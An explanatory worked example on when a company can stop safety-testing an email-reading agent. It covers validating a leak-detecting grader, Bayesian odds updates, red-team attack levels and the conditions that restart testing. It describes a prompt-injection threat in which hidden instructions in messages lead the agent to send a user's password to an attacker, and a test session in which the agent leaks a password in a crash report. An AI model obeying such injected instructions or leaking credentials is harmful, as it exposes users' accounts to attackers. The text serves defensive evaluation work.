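Suppose a company is about to release an agent that reads users' email and runs commands for them. It mainly fears that instructions hidden in a message will make the agent send someone's password to an attacker. The company decides that a leak in one of every 1,000 sessions with such messages would be unacceptable and that half that rate would be tolerable. It sets L at 100 and starts from even odds. Its threat model covers criminals who can spend up to $20,000 on an attack.

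The company first checks its grader. In a trial, engineers hide ten leaks in session logs and the grader misses four, all with the password in code. They improve the grader and hide 29 new leaks, and it finds all of them. The company can now be 95% confident that the grader catches at least 90% of leaks like these. To allow for the leaks it may still miss, the company raises the number of clean sessions it requires from 9,204 to 10,227.

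At session 3,400 the agent includes a password in a crash report. Engineers repair the filter on outgoing messages, but the company follows Littlewood and Wright and gives no credit for the repair. The leak doubles the odds of danger, so the requirement rises to 11,767 clean sessions.

The repaired agent resists every publicly known attack. The next level is an attack by specialists who study this particular agent and spend the full $20,000. Three teams try without sharing notes, and all fail. In earlier trials, teams like these had broken 90% of deliberately weakened agents and 10% of agents the company considered acceptable, so each failed attack divides the odds of danger by 9. Two failures would divide the odds by 81, just short of the threshold, and three divide them by 729. The company doesn't have to try a million-dollar attack, because that is outside the threat model.

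After 11,767 clean sessions, the company has met all but one of its conditions for stopping. It had set a limit of 2% on the chance of any new kind of failure, including minor ones, but the upper bound on that chance is 3% because testers keep seeing new ways for the agent to mishandle calendar invitations. The testers continue to session 15,000, where the bound falls below 2%, and then stop. If one of the three teams had broken in, the company would have had to fix the weakness and bring in new teams.

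### What restarts testing

The decision to stop applies to one system, one set of uses and one set of attackers. If the company replaces the underlying model, all four conditions have to be met again, because retraining can change any part of the agent's behaviour. A small repair to a filter doesn't require this, provided the engineers check that it hasn't broken anything else.

Other changes affect only part of the evidence. If a new public tool lets criminals do for $20,000 what used to cost $1 million, the company has to repeat the attacks at the higher level but can keep its 15,000 sessions. If the company lets the agent make payments, or sells it to hospitals, the old sessions no longer represent how people use the agent, so the company needs a new sample. If a user reports a leak of a kind the grader can't recognise, the company should plant leaks of that kind, repair the grader and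 run it again on the stored logs, which may contain leaks it missed.
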